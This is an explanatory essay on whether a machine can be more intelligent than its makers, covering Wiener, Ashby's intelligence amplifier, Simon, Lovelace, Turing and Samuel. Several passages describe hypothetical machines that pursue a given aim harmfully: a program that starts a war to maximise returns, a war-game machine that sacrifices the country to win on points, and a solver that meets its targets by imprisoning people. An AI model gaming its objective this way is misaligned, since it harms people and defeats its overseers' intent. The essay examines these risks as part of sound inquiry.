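# Can a machine be more intelligent than the people who made it?

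## The argument from strength

The argument from strength is that since people can build machines stronger and faster than themselves, they can, by analogy, also build machines more intelligent than themselves. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was already comparing the two kinds of machine around 1950. The comparison now appears regularly in introductions to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

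Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Machines exceed their makers in strength and speed.
2. They can do so because the power does not come from the maker's body.
3. Intelligence is like strength in the respects that matter.
4. So a machine can exceed its maker in intelligence.

Nobody seriously disputes (1), and (2) explains it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) described an old liner on which he had crossed the ocean in 1915. Its rudder had emergency hand wheels that would have taken ten or more men at full strength to hold in a storm. Normally, one quartermaster set the direction with a light wheel, and a steam engine supplied the force. A mechanism compared the positions of the wheel and the tiller and let steam into the engine until they agreed.

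A dockworker who wraps his rope round a cargo hoist's turning drum relies on the same division of labour. By the standard formula, the drum multiplies his pull by e^(μθ), where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ is the angle of contact in radians. With μ at 0.3 and three full turns of rope, the factor is about 285, so a pull of 10 kilograms holds nearly 3 tonnes. The engine that turns the drum supplies the energy to lift the load.

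Wiener also pointed out that tools are built with earlier tools. The large turret lathes of his day descended from eighteenth-century clockmakers' lathes through a chain of intermediate machines, because no unaided hand could pour, place and cut such heavy parts. Early work was imprecise. James Watt, who perfected the steam engine, was content with a piston if a thin sixpence would barely slide between it and the cylinder. Over several generations of tools, then, makers can exceed the limits of their own hands in precision as well as in force. Precision is arguably the closer parallel to intelligence, since it concerns how well a job is done and not only how much of it.

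The argument depends almost entirely on premise (3), in which "the respects that matter" covers at least four separate claims. The first (source) is that a machine's intelligence would come from somewhere other than its maker's mind, as the steam came from somewhere other than the quartermaster's arms. The second (design) is that the maker can design an ability he lacks. The third (measure) is that intelligence comes in amounts, so that one thing can have more of it than another. The fourth (room) is that it is possible to have more than the human amount. Anyone who rejects one of these claims can't use this argument for (4), but (4) might still be true for other reasons.

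### AISafety.info, Wiener and Hinton

AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on the risks of AI, gives the usual modern version of this comparison. It says that people have built skyscrapers much larger than themselves, bulldozers much stronger, aeroplanes much faster and bridges much sturdier, and that "similarly" there are good reasons to think machines can become much more capable than people at general problem-solving.

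A bulldozer is stronger than the people who made it, but the following reasons to think a machine could be more intelligent than its makers mostly don't depend on that comparison. Evolution produced human intelligence without planning ahead, and humans are only the first generally intelligent design that worked. The size of a human head is limited by the birth canal, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Signals can travel millions of times faster in a computer than in a brain, so a machine with a million times a brain's computing power could do the same computation in a millionth of the time. People can also copy an AI system as easily as they copy files, and edit it in ways they cannot edit a brain.

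Size and speed are the items on this list most like a bulldozer's strength. They also most obviously leave (3) open, since a bigger and faster calculator is still a calculator. AISafety.info adds that machines could explore a much larger space of algorithms (step-by-step methods for solving a problem) and end up "qualitatively smarter". That would establish (3), but the article gives it one line and no support, and *Human level is not the limit*, a slightly different version of the article on the same site, omits it.

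*Four Background Claims*, an essay on the assumptions behind AI safety work, argues that it would be as surprising if humans were perfectly designed reasoners as if aeroplanes could not outfly birds. This supports only the modest claim that there is room to improve on human reasoning. Still, it is a closer comparison than the bulldozer, because evolution produced both birds' wings and human brains.

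Wiener's version of the argument is about work. In a passage that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints, he called the first industrial revolution the devaluation of the human arm, because an American pick-and-shovel labourer could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He said the modern revolution was "similarly bound to devalue the human brain". In the book, he expected machines to take over "all labor performing judgments of a low level", such as running an assembly line from the readings of photoelectric cells and thermometers, or keeping a factory's accounts. He did not expect them to be used in the corner grocery or garage.

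This is a claim about what employers will pay for, and a machine can undercut a worker without doing the work better. Only for calculation did Wiener say that machines had already passed people in speed and accuracy. (The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby went further in the 1950s, and built a theory of amplified intelligence on a comparison with the steam engine.)

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on learning machines, made the stronger claim on the day the prize was announced. *AI pioneers John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton win 2024 Nobel Prize* (Niemann, Borenstein and Corder, 2024) reports him saying that AI would be comparable with the Industrial Revolution, but instead of physical strength "it's going to exceed people in intellectual ability". This was a prediction, and he gave no argument that what happened with strength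 would happen with intelligence. He went on to say that people have no experience of living with things smarter than they are, whereas before the Industrial Revolution they already lived with things stronger than they were. Horses and oxen were pumping out mines long before steam engines did, so nobody needed an argument to show that something could be stronger than a man.

### Programs and training

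Whether the claim about source is true depends a good deal on how people make AI systems. A program is a list of instructions for a computer. For much of the history of AI, programmers wrote the rules for a task themselves, move by move or case by case.

To train a machine, programmers write a program full of adjustable numbers, which gives poor answers at first. After each attempt, an automatic procedure compares the output with the right answer and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Niemann and colleagues compare the process to a teacher marking a student's attempts and handing each one back for correction. In reinforcement learning, nobody has to supply the right answer in advance, because the procedure makes actions more likely when a reward follows them, such as a won game or a higher score. A language model is a program trained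 to predict text, and its makers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

The makers of a trained system choose the method and the examples or rewards, but they do not write the numbers that training produces. One of the main points in dispute is whether that makes the resulting ability theirs, as the quartermaster's direction was his.

### Soon, conscious, dangerous

People often run the argument together with three other questions, and it settles none of them.

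Someone could accept (4), which has no date in it, and think all of the following forecasts far too early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The neuroscientist Christof Koch (2015), in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, reported that most experts expected strong machine intelligence before the end of the century. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, see nothing fundamental that would stop current methods at human level. They treat timing as a separate question, on which they are highly uncertain, but they find powerful systems by 2030 plausible.

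The argument also does not depend on whether a machine is conscious. Because (4) concerns what a machine can do, a reader who is sure that no machine could feel anything can still accept every step. Wiener similarly set the question aside when he wrote that an automatic machine, "whatever we think of any feelings it may have or may not have", would compete with paid workers exactly as slave labour does.

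The question most closely tied to this one is whether such a machine would be dangerous. *The Problem* argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably end in human extinction, and its first heading is that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. The conclusion of the argument from strength is thus the first step of a longer argument, whose later steps, about what goals such a machine would have, need their own support. Koch held that the danger depends on a machine's ultimate goals, not on how smart it is. His example was a narrow program, told to maximise investment returns at all costs, that starts a war to profit from it. Hinton thinks the danger is serious and treats it as an open research problem. In the telephone interview in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he wished for a simple recipe that would make everything okay but said he had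 none.

### What "more intelligent" could mean

If being more intelligent means being better at one task, (4) has been true for a long time. Wiener's calculating machines met that standard, and so did Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. These examples establish (4) in this sense without the analogy with bulldozers.

People who call a machine more intelligent than its makers usually mean that it is better than them at most tasks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom reserved the word "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Shah and colleagues use a lower standard, a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Researchers check such claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems used to score and compare systems.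 A benchmark covers only the tasks its designers included, so a high score on one does not establish that a system is better at most tasks.

No machine could be better than humans at every task. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, points out that humans can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and even the best possible machine can only draw against perfect play. The strictest sensible standard is that the machine be at least as good as humans at every task and better at one or more.

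The answer also depends on whom the machine has to surpass. Koch saw no principle that would prevent an AI from being more intelligent than the average person "or even any person alive", which are two different standards. A steam engine can pull harder than all the people who made it combined, but an AI system might outperform each of its engineers individually and still fall short of what they could do as a team with a library and a few years.

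*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three kinds of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Koch gives the example of a mind that arrives at general relativity in an hour, when Einstein took a decade. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on jobs that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The guide gives the example of a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. Bostrom thought that any of the three kinds could eventually produce the others, so in the long run they could all do the same tasks.

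The argument from strength fits some of these better than others. Speed and number are amounts, as horsepower is. According to the guide, Bostrom says that digital components run ten million times faster than neurons, though how fast a whole machine would think also depends on how many operations a thought takes. The gains from number are less certain. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. One commenter on the guide said that by his own count, which he had not put online, significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and he blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, which would also explain such a fall.

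The comparison with strength works least well for the quality of intelligence. "Twice as strong" has a clear meaning, but *Superintelligence 5* concedes that it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor.

### Where the five views part

There are five main views on the argument. All of them can grant (1) and (2), and they divide over (3).

- People who think that machines can amplify intelligence as engines amplified power accept (3) in full, and (4) with it.
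- People who think that a machine has only what its makers put in deny (3) on source. The steam did not come out of the quartermaster, but they trace whatever a machine gets right back to the people who built it.
- People who think that makers cannot design a mind better than their own deny (3) on design. An engineer can draw up a crane without lifting anything, whereas designing a mind is itself work for a mind.
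- People who think that intelligence is not one quantity deny (3) on measure. For them (4) is neither true nor false until someone says which tasks it covers.
- People who think that no mind can be higher in kind than the human mind deny (3) on room, but only where quality is concerned. They can accept (4) for speed and for memory.

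## The view that intelligence can be amplified as power was

W. Ross Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) gives the most detailed form of the argument from strength. Ashby directed research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester. He thought that people could immediately start building machines to surpass their own brains, even if the builders were "quite averagely human".

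Ashby wrote that the Romans must often have met engineering problems that called for great strength. They could only look for a stronger slave, or perhaps try to breed one. Neither plan could have got them very far, because they needed the natural sources of power outside the human body that Watt's engines later tapped. A workman in 1956 might have a thousand horsepower at his disposal, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. Ashby thought that people who look for a Napoleon or an Archimedes to solve their social and economic problems are making the Romans' mistake. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200, so he took human intellectual powers to be as limited as human muscles. If an amplifier multiplied intelligence as much as the workman's machines multiplied his strength, he said, a thinker could bring an IQ of a million to his problems.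 TIME's *Science* column compared the amplifier to the engine of a bulldozer.

### The stoker

Ashby expected critics to object that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. (He had already asked in 1952 whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer.) He answered by imagining medieval engineers who knew the lever, the cog and the pulley. They must often have said, he supposed, that no machine worked by a man could give out more work than he put in. They were right about levers and pulleys, since a set of pulleys that lets a man lift twice the weight also makes him pull twice the length of rope.

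In a modern factory, one man shovelling coal keeps all the wheels turning because the process has two stages. First, he lifts coal into the furnace, and the coal gains no more energy than he gives it. Then the coal burns, makes steam and turns the wheels, again without creating any energy. The energy he spends lifting the coal is separate from the energy it releases when it burns, so the first can be small while the second is large. Lifting a kilogram of coal by a metre takes about 10 joules, and burning it releases about 25 million. Even an engine that wastes 95 per cent of the heat does over a million joules of work for the stoker's 10.

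Amplification, in Ashby's sense, means using a small input to start a process that supplies much more. He proposed to amplify choices in the same way. A gardener chooses a sieve of a certain mesh, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil. The directors of a large firm similarly appoint a manager of personnel, who then chooses the rest of the staff.

### Selection in bits

The comparison works only if something plays the role that energy plays in the stoker's case. Ashby declined to inquire into the "real" nature of intelligence. He said that people have problems and want answers, so the question is where to find the answers.

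Any random sequence contains all the answers if it is long enough. Ashby's example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50^13 possible strings, or about 2^73, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. He then treated each molecule in a cubic centimetre of air as a source of binary digits, according to whether it turns left or right after a collision. He calculated that the equation appears in these digits more than a hundred thousand times a second.

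A doodling child might write the equation too, but would just as readily write that the sum is 2. Ashby said that some experience of mathematics makes the child less productive, because the child stops writing the wrong versions. He saw the same kind of selection in intelligence tests. In one, a child sees a model car, a dog and a shoe, then has to name the one the tester has covered. The child succeeds by picking the right word out of all possible words.

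Ashby's working definition of intelligence was therefore selection, or picking the right answer from a set of possible ones. Selection is measured in bits. Picking one of N equally likely options is a selection of log2 N bits, so a choice between two is one bit.

In Ashby's best-known example, a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, which is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection, since log2 of 50,000 is 15.6. Ashby counted it as some amplification that a 1-bit selection had led to a 15.6-bit one.

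The example shows that the amount of selection depends on the set being selected from as well as on what is selected, but it is a weak case of amplified intelligence. The secretary can find Green only because her employer has told her his name, which singles him out from the other 50,000. She has not found a better plumber than her employer could have.

The manager of personnel is more promising, because he may notice a good candidate whom the directors would have missed. But Ashby himself seems to have worried about deputies. The index to his journal in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive summarises one entry as "Briefing a deputy calls for the same capacity as doing the job oneself." If so, directors who had to tell their manager exactly whom to hire would only save time.

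A machine need not be limited by its designer's intelligence if he gives it a test to meet and leaves the method to it. *Intelligence Amplification*, Krippendorff's short definition based on Ashby, describes one system that generates possible courses of action and another that selects among them by an outside criterion until one meets it. The designer contributes his own intelligence by choosing the criterion and building the machine, but he does not need to know the full range of alternatives. Krippendorff's example is a chess computer. It can be no better than its programmer if he lists all the good moves for it, but it can surpass him if it works out more alternatives than he could and keeps a better record of what succeeded.

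In Ashby's own, more ambitious example, the designer asks for a form of social organisation that will be stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. The designer selects these conditions from the others he might have named, while the machine selects one organisation from all the possible ones, which is a far larger set.

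### The homeostat

To make the selection automatic, Ashby joined a system to be corrected, X, such as an economy, to a solver, S. One channel carries information from X to S, and another lets S change X. The designer builds S so that it can come to rest only when X meets the condition he wants. Until then, S keeps disturbing X. The combined system can settle only when both parts are at rest, so if it settles, X meets the condition.

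Ashby compared this with an engineer who wants ore brought up a mine shaft. The engineer finds a process that runs by itself from one state to another, and connects it to the ore so that the process can run only if the ore rises. In the solver, the process that runs by itself is the whole system's drift towards a state of rest.

Ashby had built a machine on this plan, called the homeostat. It had four boxes of components connected by feedback, so that each box's output affected the others and, in time, itself. Four needles showed the result, and he wanted all of them to stay steady at the centre. A bystander could set the boxes, or the connections between them, however he pleased. If the needles then failed to settle, S kept changing the conditions inside the boxes until they did. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations for it to try, but he took them from a table of random numbers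 and did not know which ones would work.

Picking one of 300,000 combinations is an 18.2-bit selection. The figure is lower if several combinations would have worked. For example, it is about 10 bits if one in a thousand would have.

One objection is that the variety still came from the designer, who put the table there. Ashby replied that he could instead connect S to a noisy vacuum tube, which would supply endless random variation, and have S block the noise once the condition held.

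The homeostat is good evidence for the claim about source, because Ashby did not know the settings that steadied the needles and so could not have supplied them. It is much poorer evidence that a machine can be more intelligent than its maker, because a patient person with the same switches could also have tried one setting after another. Ashby was more modest in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which offered the principles for building machines "of like power" to the brain as a regulator.

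Ashby also proved a general theorem that if the series of states in such a system reaches a limit, the limit meets the designer's condition. The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is a limit. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an appreciative page of notes on his work, points out a similar gap in his book *Design for a Brain*. He wrote there that all isolated systems of a certain kind move towards equilibrium, but some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle.

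Random trials largely avoid this difficulty. If each trial has the same chance p of hitting a solution, the chance of missing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. But finding a solution takes 1/p trials on average, which may be a very large number for a hard problem because p may be close to zero.

### How long the search takes

Ashby regarded this as the most important objection and spent the second half of his paper on it. He imagined a chessboard with ten white and ten black men, each with about six possible moves, and a machine that has to find the best next two moves, taking both sides into account. He counted about 6^10 possibilities at each of the four steps, or 6^40 altogether. By his first estimate, checking them all at a million a second would take about 4 × 10^17 years.

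That figure is far too high, because it treats all ten men as if they moved at once. A chess player moves one man at a time, so there are about 60 possibilities at each step and 60^4 altogether, or 13 million. The same machine would get through them in 13 seconds. Ashby did say his estimate was crude and could only be too high.

His better example is a problem with 1,000 components, each of which can take any of 100 values. If the machine can only test complete combinations, there are 100^1000, or 10^2000, to try. A faster machine makes almost no difference. Trying them all would take about 3 × 10^1992 years at one trial per second, and about 3 × 10^1980 years at a million trials per microsecond. But if the machine can settle each component separately, it needs at most 100 trials per component, or 100,000 in all. In general, n components with k values each need at most k^n trials if they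 must be tested together, and kn if they can be tested separately.

Ashby also gave a lower limit on the number of tests. The best possible test halves the remaining possibilities, as a good player's question does in a guessing game. Finding the answer among N possibilities this way takes log2 N tests, which is also the number of binary digits needed to write the answer down. For 10^2000 possibilities, that is 6,644 tests.

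| How the machine searches | Trials | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| All components together | 10^2000 | about 3 × 10^1992 years |
| One component at a time | 100,000 | about 28 hours |
| Halving the possibilities each time | 6,644 | under 2 hours |

The answer and the amount of selection in bits are the same in all three rows, but the rows differ in how much a trial reveals. When a complete combination fails, the machine rules out one of 10^2000 possibilities, whereas a halving test rules out half of them.

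Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, took up this part of Ashby's argument with the example of a safe. It has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, he needs about 500. Simon concluded that selectivity always amounts to some kind of feedback of information from the environment. Some of this selectivity comes from trying a path and seeing where it leads, and some from past experience with similar problems.

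This bears on what corresponds to the coal in Ashby's amplifier. In his paper, Ashby named the tendency towards equilibrium as the driving power, and he had random noise supply the candidates. But a burglar could use the same supply of random settings on the faulty safe and a sound one, and only the faulty one would open in his lifetime, because of its clicks. Ashby wrote elsewhere, in an aphorism the Cybernetics Society collected from his card index, that any system which selects better than chance does so because of information it has received. On that account, the extra selection comes from the world, through the test, which fits the claim about source better than noise does.

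### Why real problems might be searchable

Ashby knew of several ways to shorten a search, one of which is to search in a model instead of the thing itself. Leverrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, by working out what would explain the irregular motion of Uranus. A search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. The method saves time only if translating the problem, solving the model and translating the answer back takes less time than searching directly. If the model only makes each trial quicker, a problem like the one with 10^2000 combinations is still too large to search.

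Constraints help more, because they remove possibilities altogether. Four chair legs moving independently would have 24 degrees of freedom, but joined in one chair they have 6. Every law or fixed relation between the components narrows the search in the same way.

Continuity is one kind of constraint. If small changes in a design make small changes in how well it works, the machine can sample a few designs and move towards better ones. Ashby said that aircraft designers can go fairly directly to the best design where the aircraft behaves this way, but have much more trouble at certain critical speeds and flow conditions, where its behaviour changes abruptly. He thought chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain because moving a rook one square can completely change the value of a position, and few natural systems change so abruptly.

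Prior knowledge can also shorten a search. In an example of Ashby's, a searcher who wanders at random over a board of black and white squares needs about 3.6 trials to find a black one. If he knows that the black squares lie in certain quarters of the board, he can move on after meeting two white squares in a row, and needs about 2.4 trials. The saving is modest here, but Ashby pointed out that few problems are entirely new.

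He gave most weight to systems that can be divided into fully or partly independent parts. He called a system reducible if one part affects another without being affected in return, and completely reducible if neither affects the other. A machine can then search the parts more or less separately. Even a tightly connected system may become divisible for a while, when some of its variables stay constant. He also cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had calculated how many elements each relay (an electrical switch) would have to operate in a network that could perform every possible function. The number was absurdly high, but engineers used relays all the time because the functions they wanted could be split into simpler ones.

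Ashby was guessing that economies separate into parts in this way, and he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system, whose parts affect one another only weakly, gives the guess some support. He compared such a system to a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions inside them. Each room reaches an even temperature within a few hours, but the whole building takes days, so over a few hours one can study each room alone. Simon said that such systems are a tiny fraction of all those one can imagine but are common in nature.

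Simon also gave a reason why they should be common. In his example, two watchmakers each make watches of 1,000 parts. One has to assemble each watch without a break, or it falls to pieces. The other builds stable units of ten parts and combines them. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. He argued that, among complex systems, those built from stable units are the ones that have had time to evolve.

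By his account, the price of a commodity in an economy depends mainly on a few other prices and a few general quantities, such as the average price level. But he made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. This is awkward for Ashby's example, because a minimum family income works largely through what families can buy.

### What the argument needs

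Ashby's argument requires a test that the machine can apply, and a problem with enough structure for the test to guide the search. A sound safe meets the first requirement, because any machine that can turn the dials can check whether the door has opened. But the safe has no clicks, so the test can't guide the search. Ashby did not think ingenuity would overcome this problem. Another of the aphorisms is "Man adapts by conquering the reducible, the irreducible is impregnable", and he called exponential growth in time "a mathematical way of saying it can't be done".

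The test can also be the weak point. Ashby's amplifier is meant for a designer who can count the unemployed and the crimes of violence without knowing how to reduce either. But a society could meet all three of Ashby's targets by imprisoning much of its population, if prisoners do not count as unemployed and their families receive £500 a year. The machine would then have solved the problem as stated, with a result nobody wanted. People can't write a test of this kind at all for a good novel or a just constitution, though they may know one when they see it.

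Ashby's basic design also has a practical difficulty. It connects S to the real economy, so every failed trial affects people. Running the trials on a model would avoid this, but the quality of the result would then depend on how accurate the model is.

If both requirements are met, the argument answers the objection Ashby started from. The designer's own powers do not limit the selection, because he only has to recognise a solution, not find one.

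### Whether selection is all there is to intelligence

Roger Conant edited the collection that reprints the paper. In his introduction to the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he wrote that a program that selects on its author's behalf amplifies intelligence to the extent that selection is the essence of intelligence. Simon came close to saying that it is, at least for problem solving. He thought human problem solving, "from the most blundering to the most insightful", was only a mixture of trial and error and selectivity.

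Ashby's sieve makes this view hard to accept if intelligence is measured in bits of selection. Suppose that a gardener tips a million grains into the sieve and half of them fall through. Sorting each grain correctly counts as one bit of appropriate selection, so a sieve with practically no intelligence has made a million bits of it. That is about 150 times as much as the problem with 1,000 components requires.

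A defender of Ashby can say that the sieve's task is easy, since each grain is a separate problem that the mesh settles at once. Conant's summary of a later Ashby paper, *What Is an Intelligent Machine?*, suggests a better standard, by which a highly intelligent device is one that uses information efficiently to select well. This standard answers the objection about the sieve, but it also weakens the case for the amplifier. The homeostat tries settings at random and remembers nothing useful from its failures, so it is about as inefficient as a searcher can be. If a machine merely runs more trials per second than its maker, it selects more than he could, but by this standard it is no more intelligent.

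The notion of selection also leaves out how a problem comes to have a set of possible answers. Before Leverrier and Adams could search for Neptune by calculation, someone had to think of explaining the motion of Uranus by a planet that nobody had seen. Ashby's account begins after that step. He could reply that people also select explanations from a set of possible ones, and that a machine could do this too if it had a test for good explanations. The paper doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't show how to do it, and the set of possible explanations is much less well defined than the settings of a thousand dials.

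The argument also doesn't lead to a machine that is better than its maker at most tasks. Each of Ashby's solvers works towards one condition, which its designer chose, so a solver for unemployment is no help with crystallography. This may not have troubled Ashby, since in another of his aphorisms he asks "Is there a general intelligence?" and answers that a universal weapon is as likely.

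## The view that a machine has only what its makers put in

People who hold this view argue that someone has to decide what a machine will do at each step, and that any intelligence the machine shows belongs to that person. They accept that machines run faster and lift more than their makers, because the energy for that comes from fuel, but they deny that intelligence has a similar outside source.

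### A cause must contain its effect

The principle behind this view is much older than computers. In his Third Meditation (1641), the French philosopher René Descartes held that the "efficient and total cause" of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself. Nothing can produce a stone, for instance, unless it contains everything in the stone, in the same form or a higher one. Descartes used the principle to argue that God exists. He had an idea of an infinite being, and thought that no finite mind could have produced it.

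In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes applied the same reasoning to someone who has the idea of a very intricate machine. This person may have seen such a machine, studied mechanics in depth, or been clever enough to invent it unaided. In each case, he held, the cause of the idea must contain all the idea's intricacy. If the same is true of intelligence, a machine's intelligence must already have been in its designer or in something the designer learned from.

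However, Descartes recognized only a few grades of reality, with God above created things and created things above their properties. That ranking does not put a clever machine above a less clever engineer.

A further problem is that the principle applies only to the "total" cause. Critics whose objections Descartes printed with the *Meditations* pointed out that sun, rain and earth have no life, yet (as people then believed) they produce flies. He answered that either flies have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or sun, rain and earth are not their total cause. Anyone can defend the principle this way, by adding to the cause until it can account for the effect. But then the principle puts no limit on what an engineer can make, because the engineer is only part of the cause.

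### Lovelace and Turing

Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, gave the view its best-known form in 1843. She had translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In her notes to the translation, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever "we know how to order it to perform".

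There are good reasons to hold this view. A clerk with a pencil could carry out any program step by step and get the same output without understanding the problem. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, wrote that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". When a program gives a wrong answer, engineers look for a mistake that somebody made, so it seems only fair to credit people for its successes too.

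Knowing how to order a machine to produce a result is different from knowing the result. Lovelace understood this. She told Babbage she wanted to include the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many formulas, in her notes as an example of something the engine could work out before any human had. The notes set out the operations it would need.

The British mathematician Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He considered the claim that machines never do anything really new, and answered that a person's original work may also have grown from what someone taught them. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise people, saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry. This second answer is rather weak, since surprise may show only that the observer has forgotten something.

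Turing's best reply was that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to assuming, mistakenly, that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. If that were so, there would be no merit in working the consequences out. But the axioms of geometry fit on a page, and mathematicians needed centuries to find the theorems that follow from them. So Burck's sentence can be true of a computer whose conclusions are new to everyone, including its programmers.

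Turing also suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside it. In a 1947 lecture, he had compared such a machine to a pupil who learned much from his master but added much more by his own work. Lovelace's remark still holds in one sense, since people would know how to order the machine to learn, though not how to order it to do what it had learned.

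### Ashby's chess player

Ashby put his question about the mechanical chess-player to the ninth Macy conference in March 1952, one of a series of meetings at which mathematicians, engineers, biologists and social scientists discussed cybernetics. He wanted the machine to see only as many moves ahead as its designer could, say three, so that it couldn't win just by looking further ahead. To outplay the designer, it would then need better judgement of positions than he could give it.

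His solution was to have the machine try random ways of judging positions, keep those that led to wins, and drop those that led to losses. As with the homeostat, the designer would not need to know the answer.

Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener during the war, objected that randomness adds no information. He was right about the random source. A table of random numbers contains nothing about chess, and the machine could just as well try the possible strategies in order. Turing had used a similar example in 1950, finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Counting up from 51 reaches the answer, 81, on the 31st try, while drawing numbers at random takes about 149 tries on average. In both methods, the check on the digits picks out 81.

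Ashby answered in the version he published in a philosophy journal that year. According to Roger Conant's summary, he connected the question with the Argument from Design for the existence of God, which assumes that a thing cannot show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby held that a machine can show more if its designer enables it to use information from its own experience. The true designer is then the human designer together with the environment.

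This answer still requires the extra design to come from somewhere. Ashby held that selecting better than chance takes information, and he made clear in *What Is an Intelligent Machine?* (1961) that this rule applies to people too. A chess master's judgement comes from games, books and opponents. If learning from these means that a machine's skill is not its own, the same is true of the master's.

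### Wiener and Samuel

The best-known exchange took place in *Science* in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations. One of his examples was a checkers program that had learned to beat the man who programmed it.

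That man, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied four months later. According to extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or are derived from those by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion.

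Samuel had no need to deny that his program played better than he did, and he had reported in 1959 that a program could learn to do so. He was concerned with aims, and a machine can be better than its maker at winning even when the aim of winning came entirely from the maker. The conclusion of the argument from strength is only that a machine can exceed its maker in ability, so Samuel could have accepted it and still insisted that machines have no aims of their own.

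A machine can be better than its designer at a task and still be completely under the designer's control. *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Scientific American, 1950) suggested that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, but that a designer who was annoyed enough could easily weaken its play.

Wiener was less careful about these distinctions. He thought checkers programs escaped from their makers' "completely effective control", citing their original moves as evidence. But his most worrying examples are machines that pursue exactly the aim they were given. If a bottle factory's program maximises output, the owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points,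 because the rules for victory did not match the country's aims.

Samuel's reply does not answer Wiener's warning, because neither machine needs a will of its own to do this harm. Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand the elements of any machine's behaviour. He feared that they would understand too late, since a machine can finish its task long before anyone works out what it was doing.

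Samuel returned to the subject in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), a comment on a paper Wiener wrote in 1952. Wiener had expected computers to remain far below the brain in organisation and complexity, and to have no will or purpose of their own. Samuel thought Wiener had mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones and had not foreseen how much faster and more complex computers would become. He also called Wiener's later fears of automation largely unjustified. Samuel seems to have been fairly optimistic about machines' abilities and consistently unworried about any goals they might have.

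Samuel's account of intentions works best for a program whose goal somebody has written down, as he did for checkers. It is harder to apply to a trained system, whose makers may not know what aims, if any, it has acquired. Samuel could count these aims as subsidiary intentions, but he would then have to attribute to programmers some aims that they never had and would reject.

### The objection as a theorem

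Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set out two results that make the objection exact, before arguing against the usual reading of them. The first is the data-processing inequality. Let W be something a person wants to know about, X some data about it, and Y anything computed from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

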